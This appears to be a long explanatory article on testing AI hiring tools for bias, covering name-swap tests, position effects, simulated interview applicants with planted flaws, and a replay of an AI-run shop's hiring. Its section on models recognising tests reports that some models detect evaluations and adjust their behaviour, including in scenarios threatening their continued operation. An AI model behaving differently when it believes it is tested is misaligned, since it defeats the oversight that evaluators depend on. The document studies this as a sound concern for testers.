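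Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models gave women moderately higher ratings than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. All the gaps were below about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The researchers had earlier compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, and even a precise one couldn't separate bias from a real difference in qualifications, since each group contained different people. The eight-version test avoids this problem by giving every group the same 801 careers.

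Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to name the race and gender of each invented applicant. In most cases, the answers matched what the researchers intended more than 90% of the time. Without this check, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model showed no gap only because it missed the signals of race and gender.

However, a name-swap test can miss bias if a screening tool deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the application. The test will find no gap, but the model may still infer the applicant's race and gender from the rest of the text. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could do this accurately, and that removing names and pronouns made little difference to which groups passed.

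### Choosing between two candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used language models to write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. Each of 22 models then saw a job description with two CVs from that occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. Because the CVs differed in content, one might have been better regardless of the name, so Rozado showed every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that ignores names picks the same CV both times, and so picks the woman once and the man once.

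Over about 30,700 decisions, the 22 models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When each CV also had a line stating the candidate's gender, the figure rose to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference disappeared, which is good evidence that the names had caused it.

The preference also almost disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women had a negligible advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model had a statistically significant gap. With a difference that small, women would be expected to win about 53% of pairs, not 57%. Coarse scores may explain part of this, because a model that gives two CVs an 8 may still use the name to break the tie when it has to choose. Rozado argues that close pairs resemble the last stage of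 a real hire, when an employer has narrowed the field to a few similar finalists. A tool can therefore pass a bias test that uses scores and still favour one gender when it picks between finalists.

### How a preference for the first candidate distorts the result

The strongest preference in Rozado's data was for the candidate listed first in the prompt, not for either gender. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models showed this preference.

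The published averages are enough to work out what this does to a careless test. Let p₁ be the probability that the models pick the woman when she is listed first, and p₂ the probability when she is listed second. Swapping the names put her first in half the trials, so

(p₁ + p₂)/2 = 0.569 (how often the woman wins)

(p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2 = 0.635 (how often the first-listed candidate wins)

Adding the two equations gives p₁ = 0.704, and then p₂ = 0.434. A tester who always listed the woman first would have reported that the models pick women 70% of the time, while a tester who always listed the man first would have reported that the same models pick men 57% of the time.

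Testing each pair of résumés in both orders shows the direction of a bias but can still understate its size. Suppose that, with no position effect, a model would pick the woman over an equal man 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. Suppose it also strongly favors whoever comes first, which multiplies that candidate's odds by 19. When the woman is first, her odds are 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, and she wins 96.6% of the time. When she is second, her odds are 1.5 ÷ 19 = 0.079, and she wins 7.3% of the time. She wins 52% of the time on average, so a tester who balanced the order correctly would find a 52 to 48 split even though the model's underlying preference is 60 to 40. Testers should therefore report the position effect next to the gender gap. If the position effect is large, the measured gender gap is probably an underestimate.

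Even neutral labels can affect which candidate a model picks. When "Candidate A" was always the man, the models picked A 52.3% of the time. Without a test that swapped the labels, this would have looked like a small bias towards men.

### Opposite gaps that cancel

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tested six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Antipov (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. Each model wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 American occupations, for a total of 35,280. The researchers varied only the applicant's gender in the prompt. The models then scored the candidates and suggested a salary for each.

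The average gender gap in scores across all occupations was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

A small example shows how the average can miss this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs.

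| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Dental assistant | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Both jobs together | 95 of 200 | 95 of 200 |

The bottom row is equal, but a woman who wants to be an electrician is still at a disadvantage. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School who comments on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks earlier studies contradicted each other because gaps in different occupations can cancel out. He recommends auditing one occupation at a time. He also points out that the gaps are small but matter because a single model may judge many applications.

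Score gaps can also cancel out when a test compares applicants by race but not gender. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a test of five models that scored résumés one at a time. All five gave women higher scores, but most gave Black men lower scores. A tester who compared only Black with White applicants would average Black men's lower scores with Black women's higher ones.

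In the PNAS experiment, the models wrote the résumés as well as judging them. The women's résumés more often mentioned friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program trained on the remaining words could still tell, 81% of the time, which gender the model had been writing for. Stanford (2025) reports a similar problem with ChatGPT, which wrote women's résumés as if the women were younger and less experienced. In the PNAS study, the same document got a different score when only the stated gender changed, and the wording of the résumés had a separate effect. Only the first of these comparisons is a correspondence test in the strict sense. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the résumés more alike but didn't remove the bias in scoring.

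### Realistic context

Testers like short prompts because they are easy to control, but employers don't use them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how much this difference matters. They changed the names on real résumés from people in information technology and asked models to answer yes or no on whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

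With nothing else in the prompt, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details a company would include, such as its name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all invited Black applicants more often than White ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

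When the researchers cut Meta's language about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size, which suggests that language wasn't responsible. Making the models reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Nobody seems able to predict these effects from the wording, which is one more reason to test with the employer's own prompt. Karvonen and Marks's prompts only partly resembled an employer's, since most lacked a detailed job description.

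Reading the model's explanations doesn't help much either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal changed. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Several open models favoured the applicants from Black colleges. Colleges differ in prestige and other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. But the researchers had separately used invented scenarios to find the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from White people. When they set those patterns to a neutral midpoint, most of the college gap disappeared too, which makes race the most likely explanation.

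Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. The instruction worked in Karvonen and Marks's short prompts but failed in their longer ones. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5's gaps between groups persisted after it was told to follow official anti-discrimination guidance. In the PNAS study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

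### Why the studies disagree about who gains

| Test | Signal | What the model had to do | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names and pronouns | Score one at a time | Women; Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
| Rozado | First names | Choose one of two | Women, with 57% of choices |
| Rozado | First names | Score one at a time | Women, by a negligible amount |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated traits | Choose one of two | Women, with 53% of choices; Black applicants, with 52% |
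| PNAS study, in Antipov's account | Stated gender | Score one at a time | Men in male occupations, women in female ones |
| Karvonen and Marks, short prompt | Names | Accept or reject | Nobody |
| Karvonen and Marks, company details added | Names | Accept or reject | Black applicants and women |

Most of these tests found an advantage for women, and those that covered race usually found one for Black applicants. Castleman and colleagues found the same pattern using equally qualified pairs. There are clear exceptions, which several differences between the tests help to explain.

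Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a test of retrieval models, which are built differently from chat models. They turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how close they are to the job advert. These models ranked résumés with White-associated names higher in 85.1% of tests. An employer could easily use both kinds of model in one hiring system, with a retrieval model drawing up a list and a chat model picking from it.

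Training also matters. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each candidate had measured qualifications and a stated gender, race and disability status. Qualifications differed within each pair, so the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait among equally qualified candidates. In chat models, women had 13% better odds than men, Black candidates had 8% better odds than White candidates, and disabled candidates had 6% worse odds than others. Being a woman improved a candidate's odds about as much as an extra year of education.

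They then compared ten chat models with their raw versions, which had only learned to predict text. Developers turn a raw model into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies the role of demographic traits. That is true in absolute terms, but the weights on qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their earlier size. The raw models chose almost at random, and every preference becomes more visible once a model chooses consistently. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little weight, and the disability penalty shrank. Something in the training may still push models towards women and Black applicants,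 but much of the amplification could just result from less random choices.

The comparison with human employers is also rough, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while these models had to pick exactly one. Still, the chat models don't seem to have copied the racial discrimination that such experiments have found among employers.

In both Rozado's test and the PNAS study, models favoured women more in occupations with more women, but the studies differ in how much the models favoured women overall. Rozado's models favoured women in all 70 occupations, and the gap was statistically significant for all except carpenters. The correlation between the preference for women and their share of the occupation was 0.48. The forced choice may have raised the overall preference for women in Rozado's test, which also used older models.

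How the tester signals gender can matter too. When the researchers in the PNAS study stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended paying women 1.6% less on average, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more. Employers, at least in the United States, rarely see an applicant's gender stated, so a test with names is closer to what they do in practice.

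### Models that prefer their own writing

The correspondence test can also cover an applicant's choice of writing tool, which has little to do with most jobs. The tester keeps the facts the same and varies whether a person or a language model wrote the résumé. The website The State of AI describes an experiment in which language models rewrote 2,245 résumés written by people. Eight of the nine models tested consistently preferred the AI-written text to the human-written text when quality was controlled for. GPT-4o picked its own rewrite over the original 82% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were up to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

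A preference for résumés rewritten by AI is harder to call a bias than a preference for men's names, because a rewrite might be clearer, and controlling for quality depends on someone's measure of it. The advantage applicants get from using the same model as the employer is more troubling, because no recruiter would regard that as a qualification.

Castleman and colleagues could hardly have detected this preference with their planted pairs, because the same model wrote both résumés in each pair. Real applicants use many different tools, and some use none.

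*Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, tested two commercial recruitment platforms. Generic résumés written by AI scored higher than résumés written by people, even though the AI ones lacked obvious information. Identical résumés also got different scores on different attempts. A name-swap test needs to allow for this by submitting some résumés twice under the same name. If scores move by three points when nothing has changed, a three-point difference between Emily and Greg on one résumé isn't evidence that the name affected the score.

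### Stereotypes learned on the job

In all these experiments, the model starts fresh with each request. But an AI agent that hires repeatedly and sees how its hires turn out can develop a preference it didn't have at first. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago showed this in 2026 with a hiring game in which models formed new stereotypes from feedback on their choices.

An agent can shut out a whole group after a single bad hire. Suppose it recruits warehouse staff from two towns, and 80% of workers from each town do well. The agent hires one person from each. If one does well and the other doesn't, it hires only from the successful worker's town from then on. The probability that exactly one does well is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so in almost a third of warehouses the agent shuts out one town and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

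A correspondence test run before the agent starts work would miss a preference that develops later. To detect it, the tester would have to repeat the test later, with the agent's accumulated notes and records in the prompt.

### Heckman's objection

In the 1990s the economist James Heckman pointed out a weakness in tests with matched applicants. The tester matches the two groups on what the application shows, but the judge also forms a view of what it doesn't show. That view can be more uncertain, or more variable, for one group than for the other. This difference can create or hide a gap in hiring rates, even if the judge considers the groups equal on average.

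Say that a judge's estimate of an applicant is q + e. Here q is the quality visible on the résumé, and e is everything the judge fills in, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The judge accepts anyone whose estimate is above a bar, c. The acceptance rate is then

Φ((q − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Let σ be 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, and suppose that in one version the judge also marks everyone in group B down by 0.25.

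| Résumés used in the test | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, marked down by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: one point below the bar | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Strong: one point above the bar | 84% | 79% | 73% |

With no penalty, group B seems to be favoured when the tester uses weak résumés and disfavoured when the tester uses strong ones. An applicant below the bar passes only if the judge's estimate is too high by chance, which is more common in group B because its estimates vary more. That variation also leads the judge to reject more group B applicants who are above the bar. In the last column, the judge does mark group B down, but with weak résumés both groups pass 16% of the time, so the test finds no bias.

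One reply is that a gap is still discrimination, whatever the judge believes about spread. If a model rejects a woman and accepts a man with the same résumé, it has treated them differently because of gender. This reply defends only tests that find a gap, and the gap may not hold for stronger or weaker applicants.

In 2012 David Neumark, another economist, offered a fuller reply, which was to use résumés at several levels of quality. In the formula, σ divides everything, so a better résumé raises z less for the group with more spread. Between the weak résumé and the strong one, group A goes from z = −1 to z = 1, a rise of 2, while the marked-down group B goes from −1 to 0.6, a rise of 1.6. The ratio of the rises, 2 ÷ 1.6, gives group B's σ as 1.25. Halfway between weak and strong, group A is at 0 and group B is at −0.2, and multiplying −0.2 by 1.25 recovers the penalty of 0.25. The method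 assumes that the qualifications count equally for both groups, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that models gave more weight to general skills for all three disadvantaged groups, but more weight to work experience only for women and Black candidates. A difference in spread alone would have changed the weight of every qualification in the same proportion.

An employer testing a model can vary résumé quality with very little extra work, by running the name swap on weak, middling and strong résumés at the pass mark it will use in hiring. Rozado's CVs were all of similar quality, so they can't show whether the preference for women would shrink or grow if one candidate were clearly better.

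### What a null result shows

A model that picks at random passes every test in this section, because over many trials it chooses women half the time and Black applicants half the time. A model that always takes the first candidate also passes if the tester swaps the order. A model also passes if it rejects everyone or gives everyone the same score, as Grok nearly did in Webster's audit. When Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of applicants, it rejected nearly all of them, so they had to use an older Claude model to measure bias in that setting.

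The raw models in Wang and colleagues' experiment chose almost at random. They had the smallest gaps by gender, race and disability, so they would look like the fairest in the study.

A null result can come from a weak test as well as from a weak model. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of commercial and open models, argues that studies rarely confirm that their method could detect bias. A tester can check this by creating a bias on purpose, such as by adding an instruction to prefer women, and running the same résumés again to see whether the measured gap changes. In the PNAS study, it changed a great deal. If it doesn't change, the model may be missing the signal, or the scores may be too coarse to show a preference.

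Planted pairs, given to the same model with the same prompt, rule out random choice, because a coin gets half of them wrong.

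## Pretend applicants in interviews

A planted résumé contains everything that matters, so the model only has to read it. An interviewer also has to find things out by choosing questions, noticing when an answer avoids the point, and following up. A tester can check these skills with a pretend applicant, played by a person or a language model, whose background the tester has fixed in advance. With a real applicant, such as the one who applied to a shop run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs, nobody knows beforehand what there is to find out.

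The reporter Hilke Schellmann tried a simple version of this for MIT Technology Review in 2021. According to Gizmodo, an interview tool called Curious Thing gave Schellmann 8.5 out of 9 for English. Schellmann then retook the interview, reading aloud from a German Wikipedia page, and twice got 6 out of 9 for English. A second tool, MyInterview, rated the German interview a 73% match for the job. MyInterview showed preset questions on a screen, so it could not ask a follow-up question about the German. Today's chat models would easily recognise German, but they can still miss an answer that makes no sense.

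### Setting up the interview

Suppose a small hotel wants a night receptionist who will work alone, check in late guests and count the day's takings. A test has six steps.

1. Write each applicant's background, including jobs, dates, skills and reasons for leaving. An applicant who has to invent a former employer halfway through may contradict the résumé, and the agent might then reject them for a flaw nobody planted.
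2. Hide one strength or flaw, and fix the known answer. Carla's résumé lists "balancing the takings", but her manager always did the counting. The hotel shouldn't hire her for this job.
3. Decide what the applicant will reveal, and to which question. If the agent asks about takings in general, Carla says "we balanced the till every night". If it asks what she did herself, she admits that her manager did the counting. She never raises the subject.
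4. Run the interview with the prompt and tools the agent has in real hiring, including any way of contacting referees. Repeat it, because the agent may ask different questions each time.
5. Save the transcript, the decision and the agent's reasons.
6. Score the decision against the known answer, and score separately whether the agent found the flaw.

An agent can do well on one score and badly on the other. It might make the right decision for a bad reason, rejecting Carla because her answers were short, and then hire a more talkative applicant with the same flaw. It might also get her to admit the flaw and hire her anyway. The transcript shows whether the agent never asked, asked but missed the answer, or understood the answer and ignored it.

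Giving a pretend applicant a hidden strength tests whether the agent questions candidates who look weak. For example, an applicant with a thin résumé might have run the front desk at a family guesthouse for years but mention it only if the agent asks about unpaid work.

### Two sound applicants and two flawed ones

Four people apply for a job at the hotel. Amira has done the same job for two years. Ben has too, but his résumé has an eight-month gap from when he was caring for his father. Carla has never counted the takings. Dan copied his hotel experience from the advert and can't describe a single shift. Three agents interview all four.

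| Agent | Amira (sound) | Ben (sound) | Carla (flawed) | Dan (flawed) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | 100% | 100% |
| Suspicious | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0% | 0% |
| Careful | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | 100% | 50% |

The hit rate alone makes the trusting agent look perfect, and the false-alarm rate alone does the same for the suspicious one. Both agents are right about two of the four applicants, so their overall accuracy is the same. The careful agent is right about three, and its two rates show that its one mistake was accepting a flawed applicant.

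Real models can be as undiscriminating as the trusting agent. *You Are Rejected!*, a 2025 study of language models in hiring evaluations, had nine models act as human-resources managers and judge candidates from completed questionnaires. None of them rated any candidate "Not Recommended". Seven of the nine also expressed reservations about the reference candidate, so their leniency didn't come from recognising good applicants.

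### Recovering a hidden profile

Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, used a design close to this one. They took 30 anonymised résumés from Reddit, ten each in graphic design, sales and machine-learning engineering. For each field they wrote six ability profiles, such as a gifted programmer who is badly organised. They combined every résumé with every profile in its field to make 180 applicants. GPT-5 played the applicants, the interviewer and a judge. After every answer, the judge estimated how likely the applicant was to be low, medium or high on each ability.

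After 12 questions, the judge's estimates pointed to the right profile for 76.1% of applicants, compared with 16.7% from the résumé alone. The résumé figure is one in six, the same as guessing, because each résumé appeared with all six profiles and so gave no clue to the right one. The comparison shows that the interviewer drew out information the résumés lacked, but it can't show how much better interviews are than résumés in real hiring.

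The main risk was that applicants would reveal their profiles too readily. Stuart and colleagues told them not to belittle themselves, to show their abilities through examples, and to answer only what the interviewer asked. Another model then edited each answer without seeing the question. Interviewers who knew which abilities mattered learned more than those who didn't, which suggests that the applicants weren't revealing everything regardless of the question. But GPT-5 played every part, so the judge may have recognised a mediocre salesperson because the same model was playing one. Using a different model for the applicants would make the test harder to pass by accident.

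When the judge misrated an ability, it was usually only one level out, and it tended to rate extremes too close to the middle. It also tended to rate applicants with mixed abilities as equally good, average or poor at everything. This is worrying when the aim is to find one serious weakness in an otherwise good candidate.

Stuart and colleagues also inserted fixed exchanges into the evidence to see how the judge reacted. Boasts without evidence should not change the judge's estimate. A judge that could see its previous estimate passed all of these tests, while one that started afresh after each answer passed only 2%. The second judge did just as badly with irrelevant remarks, so its estimates were probably drifting at random rather than responding to the boasts.

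The steadier judge had trouble with cases like Carla's. When an applicant who seemed to have medium ability admitted to a smaller role than first appeared, the judge lowered its estimate enough in only half of the tests. It did so in 91% of tests when the applicant had seemed to have high ability.

These applicants also didn't exaggerate their abilities, as real applicants might, and the system made no hiring decisions. A tester would have to add both the exaggeration and the decisions. Checking that an interviewer asks relevant questions isn't enough either. In *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system for practising job interviews, the questions fitted the right job better than other jobs in 93.7% of sessions, but an interviewer can ask relevant questions and still accept poor answers.

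### Actors, scripts and simulated applicants

| Who plays the applicant | Realism | Consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actor | High, since people can hesitate, bluff and change the subject | Varies from one performance to the next | Pay and preparation for every interview |
| Scripted answers | Poor once the agent asks something unexpected | Identical every time | Very low after the first script |
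| Language model | Fluent, but often too helpful | Same background, different wording | Low |

Scripts work best for testing one reaction, as in Stuart and colleagues' inserted exchanges. They don't work for a whole interview, because the agent will soon ask something the script doesn't cover.

The simplest way to simulate an applicant is to prompt a model. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses a prompt that gives the model a short list of accomplishments and tells it to talk like a person and avoid long sentences. To test a hiring agent, the tester would add the applicant's flaw and the rules for revealing it.

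Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, built a more elaborate version and checked it against people. Each simulated person had a short biography, 200 invented memories, and a low, medium or high setting for six traits, including how much they would disclose. Only six of the memories were written to be useful to the interviewer. For each question, the software retrieved the five closest memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model wrote the reply. A tester could hide a flaw the same way, in a memory that is retrieved only when the agent asks about something close to it.

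The researchers then had five AI interviewers question 450 real people about weight management, Asian American identity, or AI at work, and had the same interviewers question simulated people. They compared the two sets of results on 12 measures, such as how many planned topics the answers covered and how many leading questions the interviewer asked. The average correlation was 0.86. The correlation was lower for how comfortable people felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). When a much smaller model simulated the interviewees, the average was still 0.83.

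This is good evidence that simulations can distinguish better interviewers from worse ones. In both versions, for example, interviewees got annoyed when asked a question they had already answered. But each correlation rests on 15 pairs of averages, one for each combination of interviewer and topic, so it doesn't show that a simulation can predict what happens in a single interview. These were also research interviews, in which people have much less reason to lie than job applicants do. Ivey and colleagues left out hostile interviewees.

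People cost more than simulated applicants, but not prohibitively so. Ivey and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour, so a half-hour interview cost $7.50 in pay, and 450 would cost $3,375. Actors who have to learn a background would cost more. A sensible compromise is to run most interviews with simulated applicants and repeat a sample with actors. If the agent catches Carla 80% of the time when a model plays her and 40% when an actor does, the tester should trust the lower figure.

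### Applicants who are too helpful

Simulated people often say too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and about 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. One model trained to imitate users put nearly twice as many specific details, such as reference numbers, into each turn as people did. *TRACER* (2026) found that real customers revealed information bit by bit, while customers played by Gemini and Doubao models showed "information overload" in 78% to 87% of cases.

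Job applicants are probably politer and wordier than people chasing a refund, so these gaps may be smaller in interviews. The more serious problem is that simulated people rarely become unwilling to talk. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulators stayed interested in just those cases where the real customer had lost interest. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences between people and simulations in how often they contradicted themselves or failed to cooperate, and a real applicant with something to hide may do both.

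Ivey and colleagues found that simulated people who disliked an interview question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. Real people more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. An agent tested only on simulated applicants may therefore get an obvious warning of evasion that a human applicant might not give.

Better prompts help a little. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real users' turns. Telling the simulated users to be less polite narrowed some of the differences in the results.

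A tester should also read the transcripts and set aside any in which the applicant revealed the flaw unprompted. Suppose an agent interviews Carla 20 times and rejects her 15 times, but in nine of those 15 she brought up the takings herself. The agent rejected her in six of the other 11 interviews, so its real success rate is 55%, not 75%.

### Which flaws are realistic

Reports of fraudulent applicants are a good source of flaws to plant. Andrew Losowsky, who was hiring an engineer for the American news site The Markup, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky's account, describes applicants who claimed past work that matched the advert almost perfectly but didn't fit the employers they named. One said a job at a trucking company had involved building data dashboards with journalists. When Losowsky asked for details, several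 said confidentiality agreements prevented them from answering.

One applicant even passed a reference check. Losowsky knew someone at a company on the résumé, who confirmed that the candidate had worked there and recommended them highly. But on a video call, the applicant gave vague answers and said that it was freezing in their home town, where it was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky sent a screenshot to the contact, who replied that this was not the person they had hired. An agent that only asked the contact about the name on the résumé would have missed the impersonation.

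Other applicants can do well until the interviewer changes the task slightly, so a single prepared question may not be enough to detect them. An employer quoted by Fortune (2024) described a candidate who handled the first coding question well but could not produce any sensible code when asked for a simple revision.

These reports suggest several flaws worth planting:

| Planted flaw | What should expose it |
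|---|---|
| Experience copied from the advert | Asking for an account of one ordinary day at work |
| A smaller role than the résumé implies | Asking what the applicant did personally |
| Confidentiality used as an excuse | Asking about methods or skills that no agreement would cover |
| A prepared answer the applicant doesn't understand | Changing one detail of the task |
| Someone else's identity | Having the referee confirm who is on the call |

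Such reports cover only people who got caught, so they offer no examples of liars skilled enough to avoid detection. They also come mostly from remote technical jobs, whereas an applicant for a hotel desk job is more likely to exaggerate than to be an impostor.

Exaggeration seems to be common. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) report that about 21% of applicants who completed an AI interview for a junior engineering job had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An audit of 720 other candidates on the same recruitment platform gave 21.6%. A human expert who reviewed 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's ratings. This supports the AI's judgement of the answers, but the expert saw only the questions the AI had asked, so both could have missed a skill that a better question would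 have revealed.

The share of flawed applicants changes what the test results mean for an employer. Suppose an agent accepts 90% of sound applicants and 50% of flawed ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 36% of the people it accepts are flawed. If only 21% of real applicants are flawed, the figure falls to 13%, even though the agent's acceptance rates are the same.

### The interviewer that accepted nonsense

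A video that made the news in September 2026 shows the satirist Graham Zip in a job interview with an AI avatar called Dana Whitfield. Tech Times UK reported in *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) that Zip gave the name Chick Bongo, claimed "six years of sprucewood", and said that "every pharmacist is a hallway". When asked about the ideal job, Zip wanted one that followed "the raccoon protocols". The avatar repeated these phrases as if they described real experience, and at the end it promised to be in touch about next steps.

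The video shows that an AI interviewer can fail to challenge obvious nonsense. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people have tried the same trick and failed, and people are probably less likely to share a video in which the software asks for clarification. We also don't know the outcome of the application. An interviewer may be polite to everyone while a separate program scores the transcript, much as Stuart and colleagues separated the interviewer from the judge. Schellmann's test was more informative about scoring because the tools returned scores for the German answers.

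An employer could properly test a hiring tool by sending a nonsense applicant and a sound one through it 20 times each and counting how often each one passes.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

The known answer in an interview test is only as good as the tester's idea of a bad hire. If the tester counted Ben's eight-month gap as a flaw, as some would, the careful agent's false-alarm rate would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in its behaviour, because it would have accepted two of three flawed applicants instead of one of two. An agent that rejected every applicant with a gap, without asking about it, would score better on Ben.

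It helps to plant flaws that break a stated job requirement, as Carla's does. The tester can also show several recruiters each applicant's full background, including the secret, and drop any applicant they disagree about. Stuart and colleagues required each ability level to describe something an interviewer could establish and to avoid strongly subjective terms.

The flaw must also be possible to find. Ivey and colleagues gave some simulated people poor memories, but experts who read the transcripts struggled to tell which ones. If experienced human interviewers can't find a planted flaw either, an agent's failure to find it is weak evidence that the agent is incompetent. Interviews by people also give the tester a human score to compare with the agent's.

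Scoring the transcripts also takes judgement. Ivey and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately on matters such as whether a question was leading or unclear (0.62 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two people should therefore judge independently whether the agent found the flaw.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that Carla is a pretend applicant may question her more carefully because it predicts that someone will check its work, or less carefully because no real hotel will be harmed.

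Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gets 0.5, and the models got between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent, as it does when it runs a hire.

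The clues that reveal a test may have little to do with the applicant. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model's score fell to 0.62 when the researchers controlled for the format of the prompts, and some models did no better than chance. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models reacted more to whether the task was plausible than to how realistic the scenario looked. For a hiring test, this suggests using a real advert, the employer's usual prompt and a normal reason for the interview before spending much effort on the applicant's accent or home town.

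Models sometimes, but not always, behave differently when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising a test and adjusting to it, GLM 5.1 scored 39%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Those tests placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, which are very different from interviewing a receptionist. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing open models' remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

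A model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

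None of these studies measured hiring, so nobody knows how much recognition affects an interview test. An employer that already uses an agent can look for signs of this effect by comparing test interviews with real ones for the same job. If the agent asks six follow-up questions per pretend applicant and two per real one, its test scores probably overstate how well it does in real interviews.

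## One shop's hires, replayed with seven models

Testers can use a real applicant instead of inventing one by replaying a past hiring decision. They save the information an AI agent had when it made the decision, give it to the same model again or to other models, and count what each decides. Andon Labs, an AI research company in San Francisco, did this in 2026 with someone who had applied to work in a shop run by its agent, Luna. Seven models each assessed the applicant three times, and all 21 runs recommended hiring, though it is much less clear whether that was the wrong decision.

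### The first hires

In spring 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna advertised for staff, received more than 100 applications, and interviewed about 20 people. It hired two of them, or three according to Pirate Wires (2026). Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

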